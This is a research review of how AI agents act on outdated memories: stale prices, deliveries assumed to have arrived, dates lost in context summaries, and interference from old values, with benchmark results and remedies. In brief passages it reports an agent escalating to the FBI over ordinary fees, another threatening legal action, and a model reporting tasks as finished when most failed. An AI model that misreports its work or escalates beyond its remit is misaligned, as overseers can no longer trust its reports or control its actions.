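There is much less evidence about prices than about files. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a small pilot study at four online merchants, shows why errors would be easy to make. None of the merchants provided a signed offer before the agent had to commit, so its only evidence of a price was its own record of what it had seen. Three of the four sites also had inconsistent information. One advertised a starting price lower than any price on offer for the dates in question. The pilot stopped before checkout, where an agent might still have noticed a changed price.

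Looking at the page again does not always help either, because AI search services sometimes answer from a saved copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested this by asking each service about a web page twice at the same time, once normally and once, as a control, with a random tag in the address that forced a new download. If saved copies made no difference, outdated answers to the normal question should have been about as common as wrong answers to the control. Anthropic's service gave 20 outdated answers and 3 control errors, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference for xAI (12 and 4) is suggestive, and the results for Google (17 and 13) and OpenAI (10 and 9) show no clear difference.

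Documented cases of an agent paying or quoting a price that had since changed are hard to find. The closest case concerns a different property of a product. *ERRAND* (2026) describes an agent that fills orders in a simulated world and has a stored note saying that an item called an oil bomb takes a short fuse. The agent checked the note at step 503, when it was correct. The requirement changed at step 641. When an order came in at step 720, the agent relied on its note, and the customer rejected the delivery because the fuse was wrong. The case raises the question of when agents should check their notes, since this agent did check, but 138 steps before the requirement changed.

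Some simulated businesses are not designed to show whether agents rely on outdated prices. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), language models run online shops for a simulated year and negotiate with suppliers, but the lowest price that an honest supplier will accept for a product stays the same all year. The simulation includes a shortage of raw materials that was meant to raise costs, but the program never applies the increase. The benchmark does measure whether an agent that has negotiated a good price gets it again on the next order. An agent that fails to do so has forgotten or ignored a price that is still available, rather than relied on one that no longer is.

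### Deliveries that have not arrived

A well-known error about task status comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models ran a simulated vending machine business. The models ordered goods by email and received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, they often assumed the goods had arrived, although the delivery might come later in the day. They then told a second agent to restock the machine, and that agent reported errors because there was nothing to put in it.

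Some of the models took the errors as a sign of a much bigger problem and never recovered, where a person would have waited a few hours or checked the storage again. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime.

The model had treated a forecast as a fact. This was not strictly a stale record, because "the goods are here" had not been true yet. Claude 3.5 Haiku made the error that fits the definition. It checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and correctly found nothing. It did not check again after they came, and kept emailing the supplier, threatening legal action over a delivery it already had.

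Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar mistake. After hundreds of messages in which it had given up on the business, it reread the delivery email. The email still had its date, so the model could work out that the supplier had sent it after the failed attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

These failures do not seem to come from running out of space in the context. Across nine models, the day a model stopped selling was almost unrelated to the day its memory was full (a correlation of 0.17). Haiku stopped selling after eight days on average, more than three weeks before its memory was full. But each model had only five runs, the models are now old, and Backlund and Petersson do not count how many runs failed because the model misjudged a delivery.

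Later versions of the task provide little evidence about whether the error persists. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor with delayed and failed deliveries, which should make misjudgments more likely. But its headline score is the agent's bank balance after a year, and an agent can lose money for many reasons besides these misjudgments.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about recent models, each of which managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. In one run, Kimi K3 saw that its warehouse held 4,701 items in total and tried to restock seven sites while another order was still on its way. The simulator rejected all 49 transfers because the warehouse had too few of the products requested. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which the 2025 models failed to do. It had apparently relied on the total without checking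 individual products, rather than mistakenly believing that the order had arrived.

In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of several sites when only three units were left. The simulator rejected the transfers, and the agent sent the three units to one site instead. Five days later it tried the same impossible transfers and made the same correction. It seems to have kept the old plan but not what it had learned from the rejection. Shi and colleagues stress that these cases do not show how common the errors are. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, so such a misunderstanding no longer seems to ruin the business.

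Agents can also err in the other direction. In simulated supply chains, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that language models, like people in the same task, consistently give too little weight to goods already on the way and order as if some of them were not coming. So agents have no general tendency to treat ordered goods as delivered, and which error they make probably depends on how the task presents the order.

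### Dates that get lost in a summary

Gemini 2.0 Flash could put events in the right order because the delivery email had a date on it. Such dates are among the first details that compaction removes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a complete record as one that attaches four times to each stored fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the agent recorded it, and when the agent replaced it. In the example of the $40 sensor, the agent recorded the price on Monday, and the price stopped being true on Thursday. If the agent corrects its record on Friday evening, the record was out of date from Thursday until then. The agent can fill in when a fact stopped being true only after learning of the change, but it has the recording date from the start, and that date at least shows how old the information is.

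Typical compaction instructions do not require this date. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) is for a handover summary with the progress so far, the main decisions, important observations and the next steps. It does not mention when the agent observed anything. A compression prompt in *MemFolder* (2026) even forbids the model to attach a memory's date to "timeless facts". Leaving out the date saves space and is harmless for a person's place of birth. But a model could easily treat "the sensor costs $40" as timeless too, because it also contains no date.

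*The Sleeping Agent* (2026) measured how much information about time ordinary summaries keep. Only about 3% of time expressions appeared word for word, compared with about 5% of mentions of events and 8% of names. The true loss is probably smaller, since a summary can give a date in different words. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy on questions about time by 31 percentage points and barely lowered accuracy on other questions. The models could evidently preserve dates and had left them out because the instructions did not mention them. The test used conversations, so we don't know whether file readings and prices would show the same gain.

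A summary can also lose indirect signs that something is temporary. "I'm working from Lisbon" suggests a temporary stay, but a note that the user "works from Lisbon" does not. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) studies this loss by changing only the verb form in the user's statement and checking whether the difference remains in the agent's notes.

Repeated compaction makes these losses harder to repair because, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, each further summary can only discard more. If the first summary leaves out the date of a price, the second can't restore it.

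Losing a value altogether can be safer than losing only its date, because an agent that has kept a price of "$40" without a date has no obvious reason to check it again. *RecreationWorld* (2026) describes an agent whose context shrank from 241,978 tokens to 23,297. The summary kept file paths, measurements and unfinished tasks, but not the full description of what was on the screen. If the agent needs that description, it has to look at the screen again. Such repeated work is a common annoyance of compaction, as *You don't need long context* (2026) notes, but it shows the agent the current state.

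### Planned, half done or done

Compaction can also make it unclear whether the agent has done something or only intends to. Suppose that in one session an agent has emailed a customer an invoice for $900, and in another it has only decided to send it. Both histories could lead to the summary line "Invoice for $900, by email". *KVMem* (2026) makes the general point that if two different histories produce the same summary, the model cannot tell from the summary alone which of them happened. In this example, the agent might send the invoice twice or not at all.

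Most compaction prompts call for the status of the task, though most don't call for dates. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 17 call for the remaining work and 18 for the decisions so far. The model that writes the summary therefore has to work out the task's status, and it can get this wrong. Once the original history is gone, the agent can't distinguish the summarizer's conclusions from what the tools returned.

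Min and Chen examined this with an agent that used simulated apps for email, payments and similar tasks. The agent failed in 44 of 270 runs, and they analyzed 35 of these failures after excluding a faulty task. In 29 of the 35, the agent caused the failure by following a specific line of a summary. No tool result supported 22 of these lines, and three lines contradicted a tool result.

But wrong status was a minor cause of failure in this test, since most of the faulty lines were not about what the agent had already done. In 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. For example, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for, and the summary turned this into sending the whole list. Only three runs failed because the summary contained a false statement about the current state. Six more failed because the agent continued with an earlier choice or because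 the summary presented a partial result as complete. The 35 runs came from only ten task scenarios, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Min and Chen also report that 67.7% of the open tasks in the summaries had no source in the tool results. These are not necessarily errors, because a task that still lies ahead will often have no such source. Min and Chen still delete every summary line without one, but the original request stays in the context, so the agent can work out the next steps again. Across two sets of tasks and two models, deleting the lines raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

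In one case from *Slipstream* (2026), an agent had partly verified a candidate named Tom and had not yet verified two others. It should have continued with Tom, but the compaction summary misrepresented the situation and the agent went wrong. Most such deviations appeared within a few steps of compaction. The agents in these experiments used fairly small models, which may write worse summaries than the best current ones.

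Good summaries can preserve the status of a task. In one case from *CompAct-Bench* (2026), an agent had found a list of prize winners but had not yet resolved a clue about a paper. Twelve models summarized its work, and all twelve summaries marked the clue as unresolved. Agents that continued from these summaries succeeded within two to five more actions. *CompAct-Bench* presents this as an easy case, because there was little to remember and nothing was half done.

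Measurements of how often agents redo finished work after compaction are harder to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a related problem that does not depend on summaries. An agent makes a payment, and its program crashes before recording that the payment went through. The record still lists the payment as pending, so the agent that takes over may pay again. The usual protection is to give each payment an identification number before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. The payment system can then recognize the second request and return the result of the first, even though the agent's record is wrong.

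Jarmak also warns against trusting an agent's claim that it has finished. In an evaluation of four models on 50 programming tasks, one model submitted a solution every time, but only 44% of its solutions passed independent tests. Those errors may not involve old information, because a model can misjudge its own work. A false report of completion is therefore weak evidence of a stale record unless the log shows that the report was once true.

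## Choosing the current version when an old one is also in view

After an agent rereads a file or looks up a price again, the old value stays in its context next to the new one unless software removes it, and the model sometimes still answers with the old one. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts memory for newer information on the same subject. The confabulating patients' false positives, which rose from run to run, look like an extreme case of this.

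### A stream of changing values

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard test of proactive interference for language models. The model reads a stream of updates, which might begin "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". Visual art later changes to Basquiat and finally to seascape. At the end, the model must give the current value of every category, so the right answer for visual art is "seascape". The full test had 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 values in mixed order.

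The task requires little searching, because the answer is always the category's last value in the stream. Medium-sized and large models made no errors with three values per category. Accuracy then fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubled. At 400 values per category, all but one of the medium-sized models scored zero, while the large ones still did fairly well.

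Most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. These values usually came from just before the final one when there were few updates, and from further back when there were more. Under the heaviest load, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the stream.

More updates also make the stream longer, which could cause errors by itself. Wang and Sun therefore kept the length constant and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right about two categories but scored below 5% when it had to report all 46. Length therefore can't be the only cause, but this test varied the number of answers, not the number of old values. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) controlled for length more directly in *When Context Changes* by giving GPT-4o 320-line prompts with or without old values of the variable in question. GPT-4o answered every prompt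 without old values correctly, but when the prompt contained 64 old values, it gave one of them in 7 of 50 cases.

Telling the models to forget did not help much. Wang and Sun inserted instructions such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" after most of the outdated values. With 100 values per category, accuracy improved by less than ten percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell. The errors now clustered around the values just before the instruction. In another variant, the models first had to describe where in the text the answer was. They correctly located it at the end, but their accuracy did not improve.

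Mentioning an old value to rule it out can even make errors more likely. In some of Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the user says that "visual" is no longer their chosen learning style. When this remark came shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value 37% of the time, compared with 15% when it came much earlier. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either case.

Wang and Sun had more success when they inserted a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant answered, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45. But accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew, and the fake exchange makes everything before it less influential, including information that an agent may still need.

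### First values and latest values

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave similar streams to 39 models and asked for either the latest or the first value in a category. Asking for the first value tests retroactive interference, in which newer information disturbs memory for older information. Both questions used the same streams, so differences in the material cannot explain the results.

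With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both first and latest values. With 300, they averaged 25% on first values and only 3% on latest values. Over the whole range, all 39 models did worse on the latest values. In comparable experiments, people tend instead to lose old associations more easily than new ones, though this depends on the task.

Chattaraj and Raj also classified 9,753 wrong answers to the question about the latest value, including some from 15 further models with incomplete data. In 56.1% of cases the model gave an earlier value from the right category, and in 42.5% it gave no value. Only 0.2% of the answers were values that had never appeared, so almost none of these errors would count as "confabulation" in the usual AI sense.

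Across both questions, more than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of doubt, so a user can't expect to recognize an outdated price from the wording of an agent's answer. All the explicit refusals came in response to the question about the latest value, and they made up 8.6% of the cases in which the model gave no value.

The models differed greatly in how accurately they gave the latest values. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy across all difficulty levels into a score with a maximum of about 188. For latest values, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored only 22, although o1's score for first values was almost perfect. Wang and Sun had noticed that reasoning models tended to run out of output space on this task, which may have contributed to o1's low score.

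Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but in Chattaraj and Raj's broader sample, size predicted only how well models remembered first values.

### One outdated statement among four

An agent's notes are more likely to contain one or two old versions of a fact than 300. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single old version is enough to cause errors. It used a benchmark of numbered statements, in which a later statement replaces an earlier one on the same matter. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Thomas Kyd. Of the 100 questions, 74 had an older, conflicting statement.

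In a first experiment, a search program selected statements for each question, and the researchers varied how much text it could return. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly with up to 64 tokens of text and 32% with up to 512, even though the newest statement was always included. On the 74 questions with a conflict, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The old statement was also always included, so the extra text seems to have made an already difficult choice harder.

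The main experiment kept the amount of text the same by showing the model four statements for each of the 74 questions. One version included the newest statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one. In both versions, the same instructions told the model that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones and that it should rely on the statements even where they contradict ordinary knowledge.

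| Model | Newest and three unrelated statements | Newest, outdated and two unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 correct (100%) | 33 of 74 correct (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 correct (100%) | 65 of 74 correct (87.8%) |

In all 50 cases where an answer went from right to wrong, the model gave the outdated value. Neither missing information nor a longer prompt can explain this, since the prompts always included the newest statement and were almost exactly the same length.

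But most of the outdated values also had the advantage of being true. For example, the benchmark first gives Paris as the capital of France and Priscilla Presley as Elvis Presley's spouse, then changes these to Harare and Charles the Bold. Without seeing any of the statements, Qwen2.5-7B got none of the 74 conflict questions right by the benchmark's standard, but it got 19 of the other 26 right. Its training evidently did not favor the new values.

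The errors depended on the outdated statement. Without it, both models overrode their training every time, so training alone was not the cause. The experiment can't show whether the models chose the outdated statement because it was older or because it agreed with what they already knew. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the statements or using unfamiliar names to separate the two explanations.

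The effect could well be smaller for an agent's own records, because a model is unlikely to have learned a particular supplier's price in training. But the effect would probably not disappear. In Wang and Sun's streams, the values were in random order, so training did not systematically favor the old ones, and models still returned them.

An earlier version of the prompt encouraged the model to answer "unknown" when in doubt. Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" to 38 of the 74 questions when the outdated statement was present and to 34 when it was absent, so these answers were a poor indicator of whether its information conflicted.

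### An explanation from attention

Most of the proposed explanations concern attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each word or word fragment it produces, the model gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. Two prices for the same sensor differ mainly in their position and amount, so they may receive similar weights.

Guo and colleagues analyze a simplified model in which the chance of giving a value equals its weight. Suppose there are *k* old values, and the current value has *r* times the weight of each of them. If the model chooses among these values only, its chance of giving the current one is

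P(current) = *r* / (*r* + *k*)

If the current value has 20 times the weight of each old value (*r* = 20), the model is right 95% of the time with one old value, 50% of the time with 20 and only 9% of the time with 200. Accuracy falls because the combined weight of the old values grows with their number. A model could avoid this if *r* grew along with the number of old values.

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, makes the simpler assumption that all versions get about the same weight, so a model that sees *n* versions is right about one time in *n*. This is too pessimistic, because it predicts 33% accuracy with three versions, whereas Chattaraj and Raj's models averaged 94%. Models must therefore make considerable use of the order of the updates, though imperfectly.

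Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage because every later position can attend to it. They did not test this, and it is hard to reconcile with some of the errors Guo and colleagues found. When there were two old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave the more recent one in all 54 of the errors where it answered with an old value. With eight old values, it gave the most recent one in 44% of such errors, compared with the 12.5% expected if it had picked among them at random. The studies used different materials, and it is still unclear which old values are most likely to intrude.

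Guo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the current value from the internal states of several small models as they were about to answer. Even when the model went on to give an old value, the classifier assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. When trained on shuffled answers, the classifier assigned it only 3% to 6%. The internal states therefore clearly contained information about the update, although a classifier can detect information that the model does not use.

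In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was about one point and could be due to chance.

A difference in attention might accompany the errors without causing them, so the researchers changed the attention directly. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, they switched off the attention heads (the units that compute the attention weights) that favored old values. This corrected 38% of the errors, compared with 9% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. In larger models, they shifted attention from the old values to the current one. Accuracy rose from 42% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 81% in Mistral-7B, but a cruder version of the intervention hardly changed accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B.

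These experiments show that attention can determine which version a model gives. They are weaker evidence that misdirected attention caused the original errors, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. Shifting attention helped that model a lot, but its attention had not clearly differed between wrong and right answers beforehand.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) points to a different fault. In its memory task, models often attended to the right item but still misread it. Sharpening their attention barely helped, while removing the content of distracting items helped more. An old value may therefore interfere even when the model is attending to the new one.

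### Results for newer models

Wang and Sun finished their tests in May 2025, and Poikarayil and colleagues used fairly small models. Guo and colleagues tested some stronger models on 36 dialogues in which a record received 256 outdated identifiers before its current one.

| Model | Gave the current value | Gave an old value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
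| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the first two models could write only a sentence of reasoning, while the other three could write thousands of tokens. Still, simple updates no longer seem to be much of a problem for reasoning models, at least when the question concerns a single item. GPT-5's mediocre score in Chattaraj and Raj's study may be due to the 46 categories in the study's streams.

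The stronger models also did well at making decisions. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 had to book venues or schedule sessions after the requirements had changed several times. Each made the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining responses were incomplete or in the wrong format, and none contained a readable decision based on an old requirement.

Both models had much more trouble with long logs. In one task, 2,048 operations moved parcels between 16 storage slots, and the model had to say which parcel was now in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses reached the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt stated the current contents of every slot.

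Guo and colleagues present this as the same failure in a more complex setting, but it could easily be a different one, because the model has to follow a long chain of moves to find the right parcel, and a single mistake also produces a wrong answer. Either way, an agent that can look up the current state should do so rather than reconstruct it from the log.

Nearly all of these tests use direct questions about the current value. Such questions are probably the easiest case, since *STALE* (2026) found that models often fail to act on an update even when they recognize that the old memory is outdated.

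### Suppressing old entries inside the model

Xie's remedy, SleepGate, is inspired by sleep, when the brain is thought to strengthen some memories and weaken others. At intervals, one component looks for stored entries on the same subject and flags the earlier ones as superseded. A small network then gives each entry a retention score between 0 and 1. In the full design, the system keeps entries with high scores, deletes those with low scores and consolidates those in between by merging them into summaries.

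The version Xie tested only reduces the attention that low-scoring entries receive, without deleting or merging any. It multiplies an entry's weight by the fifth power of its score, so an entry with a score of 0.01 keeps one ten-billionth of its original weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

Xie tested this on a model with 793,000 parameters, about 200 times smaller than even Pythia-160M. With SleepGate, the model gave the latest value 99.5% of the time after five updates and 97% after ten. Accuracy dropped to 73.5% after 15 updates and 16.5% after 30, when most of the errors were old values. The network was apparently no longer detecting which entries were out of date.

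SleepGate far outperformed the five alternative methods, none of which exceeded 18%. But the same model without any special treatment scored only 8% even when there was a single value and so no interference. It had barely learned the basic task, so its poor results with more values are weak evidence about interference. The experiment shows that a network can learn to suppress outdated entries in a tiny artificial setting. It is unknown whether this would help a full-sized model or whether consolidation would add anything.

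### Choosing the version by a fixed rule

Software can also make the choice outside the model. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, used the same benchmark of numbered statements as Poikarayil and colleagues, but had the language model list every statement that answered the question, along with its number. A line of ordinary code then picked the statement with the highest number. For *The Marriage of Figaro*, the model would list both Beaumarchais and Kyd, and the code would select Kyd.

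Using this procedure on the longest history, about 262,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini answered 82% of simple questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 93%. The best published memory system had reached 54%. The two models still had difficulty with questions that required combining several facts, answering 27% and 41% correctly.

Most of the benefit came from dividing the task into two steps, listing the candidates and then choosing the newest, although the paper's original title, *Don't ask the LLM to track freshness*, suggests that it came from the fixed rule. The whole procedure improved accuracy on simple questions by 10.8 percentage points on average, and by 21 points with the longest history. When a language model made the final choice instead of the code, accuracy fell by only 2 points on average, and not at all with the longest history. Once the candidates were in a short list, the model could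 usually tell which was newer.

This doesn't hold for every model. In Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had only four statements to choose from and chose wrongly more than half the time. The rule still has advantages with a better model, because the same list always leads to the same choice and people can check afterwards why the system made it.

Guo and colleagues tried a related method in which software identified the current value by rule and repeated it just before the question, leaving the old values in place. Accuracy rose from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B and from 41% to 99% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. If the software can already identify the current value, having it remove the old values or answer the question directly seems safer than having it add a reminder.

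"Newest wins" is also the wrong rule for some questions. On a benchmark of more natural conversations, Reddy and Challaram's procedure answered 26 of 45 questions correctly, compared with 29 for a model that answered directly. The difference could be due to chance, but one of the procedure's errors was on a question about the user's previous status, where the newest value is wrong by definition. The rule also needs reliable dates or numbers, which summaries often leave out, and a way to recognize what counts as an update. In the dialogue about learning styles, the last statement that mentioned a style said that "visual" was out of date, so a rule that used the latest mention could return the outdated style.

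Sometimes nothing indicates which version is current. In a test from *MoM* (2026), two reports placed the same object in different locations, with no indication of which was more recent or more reliable. A memory system that overwrites the first report with the second gives one confident answer, which is right about half the time. *MoM*'s proposed system kept both reports and flagged the conflict in every query. After a later check established the object's location, the system answered correctly in 97.9% of 140 cases.

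## Acting on a memory after evidence that it no longer holds

The tests of competing versions gave each new value explicitly, as in "visual art: Pollock". People seldom update an assistant so directly. A user who cycles to work may mention a broken leg in a later conversation without mentioning the commute, and the assistant then has to infer that its old record no longer applies. STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether language models make this kind of inference and whether their advice changes accordingly.

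### The cyclist with the broken leg

The cyclist's two statements don't explicitly contradict each other, and each was true when the user made it. Recognizing the conflict requires knowing that people don't ride a bicycle with a broken leg.

STALE has 400 such pairs, divided equally between two kinds of conflict. In a Type I conflict, both statements concern the same fact. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) gives the example of a user who lives in Seattle and later talks about setting up utilities in a new apartment in Austin. In a Type II conflict, a change in one fact undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief about the commute. Type II is harder because it requires knowledge of how the two facts are connected.

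Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts checked them. The two statements are among 50 conversations with a total length of up to about 150,000 tokens. The model then gets three questions, which for the cyclist might look like this:

- State resolution is a direct question about the old belief: "Does the user still cycle to work?"
- Premise resistance is a request that takes the old belief for granted: "Which lights should the user buy for the ride to work?" It must not contain anything from the newer statement, so it sounds like a question from someone who missed the news.
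- Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request from the user whose answer depends on the new situation: "I have an early meeting at the office tomorrow. How should I plan my morning?"

### Recognizing, objecting and adapting

*STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code repository, gives each system's percentage of correct answers. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Type I conflicts and the second is for Type II.

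| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the false premise | Adapts its advice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 / 21 | 10 / 9 | 42.5 / 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
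| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a memory system. It recognized 92% of Type I changes when asked about them directly, but objected to only 30% of requests that assumed the old situation still held. The others in this group all did much worse on these requests.

Models may detect more conflicts than they report. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two incompatible instructions about which persona to adopt. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked whether both instructions could be satisfied together, but in only 22% of ordinary answers. A similar failure to report conflicts could explain some of the low scores in STALE, although the study tested conflicting instructions rather than outdated memories. Even so, recommending bicycle lights to a user with a broken leg would be unhelpful whether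 or not the model had detected the conflict.

Models don't always recognize a change before adapting to it. Claude Opus 4.6 adapted its advice in 36.5% of Type II cases but recognized the change in only 21%. A model might recommend a taxi because of the user's leg without working out whether the user still cycles.

All 1,200 questions in STALE concern something that has changed, so a model that habitually distrusted old information would score well. The scores do not measure how often a model discards a memory that is still true.

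The results are also getting old, since Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026 and GPT-5.4 from March. In August, Sun and He ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 39.5% overall. It again did worst at rejecting the premise, scoring 21.5% for Type I and 12.5% for Type II. But Sonnet 5 saw only a short selection of passages, which contained both the old and the new statement in just 58% of scenarios. Missing evidence may therefore explain many of its errors.

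*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Type II conflicts to a different task, in which an agent rejoins a team after its teammates have changed things. With the simplest memory method, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5-122B 28% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22%. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones because the task is different, but the differences between models are still large.

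### Retrieving the new value without using it

Models can fail to act on new evidence even when their memory system retrieves it. STALE examined this in LightMem, which had the highest overall score of the five existing memory systems that the paper tested. For requests for advice, the new evidence was among the 20 records that LightMem retrieved in 67.8% of cases, but the answer still failed in 78.6% of those cases. For requests with a false premise, LightMem retrieved the new evidence more often (77.5%), but 99% of the answers still failed.

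Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the new statement. It compared the statement with the three most similar existing records, which included the old one in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of these old records as needing an update. The old and new records therefore remained side by side. Poikarayil and colleagues found that a single outdated statement can cause errors in this situation.

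LightMem ranked the old evidence first for 84.5% of the requests with a false premise, but for only 25.5% of the requests for advice, which do not mention the old situation. Most of the advice was still wrong, so leaving the old belief out of the request is evidently not enough to prevent errors. However, LightMem ran on GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model would probably make better use of the same records.

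Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, found a similar gap in agents that act through tools. In one task, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. They change the amount in a later session. In another session, the agent has to issue the refund and can find the amount only in its memory.

One version of the agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, searched its memory for passages similar to the current request. In 55 episodes with a changed fact, the latest value was in the retrieved text, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining share the ignore rate:

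ignore rate = 1 − 30/55 ≈ 45%

The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the software counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A human who checked 100 cases found seven in which the agent had used the value in a form the software missed.

The word "ignore" is also slightly misleading, because the retrieved text often contained both the old and new amounts, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent sometimes chose the old amount, sometimes asked the user, and sometimes averaged the two.

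The form of the memory made a large difference. The table shows how often the agent completed tasks that depended on a changed fact.

| Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for similar passages | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| List of facts, overwritten when they change | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |

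Agents that received the full transcripts of earlier sessions succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases, even though the transcripts also contained the old values. So an old value does little harm here if the agent can see the order of events. In a later check on the customer support tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 75% of cases with the search and in 100% with the list, the summary or the full transcripts.

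Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time even with full transcripts, for a different reason. It quoted the correct refund but declined to issue it without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence that anyone had approved the new amount was its own earlier messages to the customer. The benchmark counts this as a failure, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent overlooked a current memory. A company might well prefer this behavior, since a fraudster could also talk an agent into a larger refund over several sessions.

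Information about time can also mislead a model. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current calendar entry that put a meeting in Room B and an old note that put it in Room A. The 8B model never followed a plain note. But when they removed the note's label, dated it later than the calendar entry, and made other changes, the model followed it every time.

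A difference of just one day produced most of this effect. The larger models were better at reading the dates than the smallest model, and the false date misled them more. A later date is normally a good reason to prefer a record, so it is hard to call this a failure to notice evidence. When software resolved the conflict before the model saw it, all four models were almost always right.

### Deciding when the new evidence arrives

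CUPMem, the STALE developers' own remedy, also resolves conflicts before anyone asks a question. It sorts everything it knows about the user into categories, such as health or daily routine, with a more specific slot for each kind of fact. After each conversation, it goes through four steps:

1. A language model picks out statements that suggest a change in the user's situation, such as the broken leg.
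2. CUPMem collects the old records that the change might affect. It looks in the same slot, in other slots that the change could plausibly reach, and among the most similar records anywhere in memory. In this way, the leg can lead to the record about cycling.
3. The language model decides for each old record whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown.
4. When a question comes in, only active records count as current. Stale records serve as history. If a question presupposes something stale, CUPMem blocks the assumption.

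The "unknown" mark is useful in the cyclist's case. The agent can tell from the leg that the user can't cycle to work, but not how they get there now, so it has nothing to replace the old record with.

CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same language model, GPT-4o mini. Most of the gain came from recognizing changes and rejecting false premises. Its advice scores were only 32% for Type I and 43% for Type II, well below those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. In most Type I cases, then, CUPMem correctly reported that a belief was out of date, but its advice did not reflect the change.

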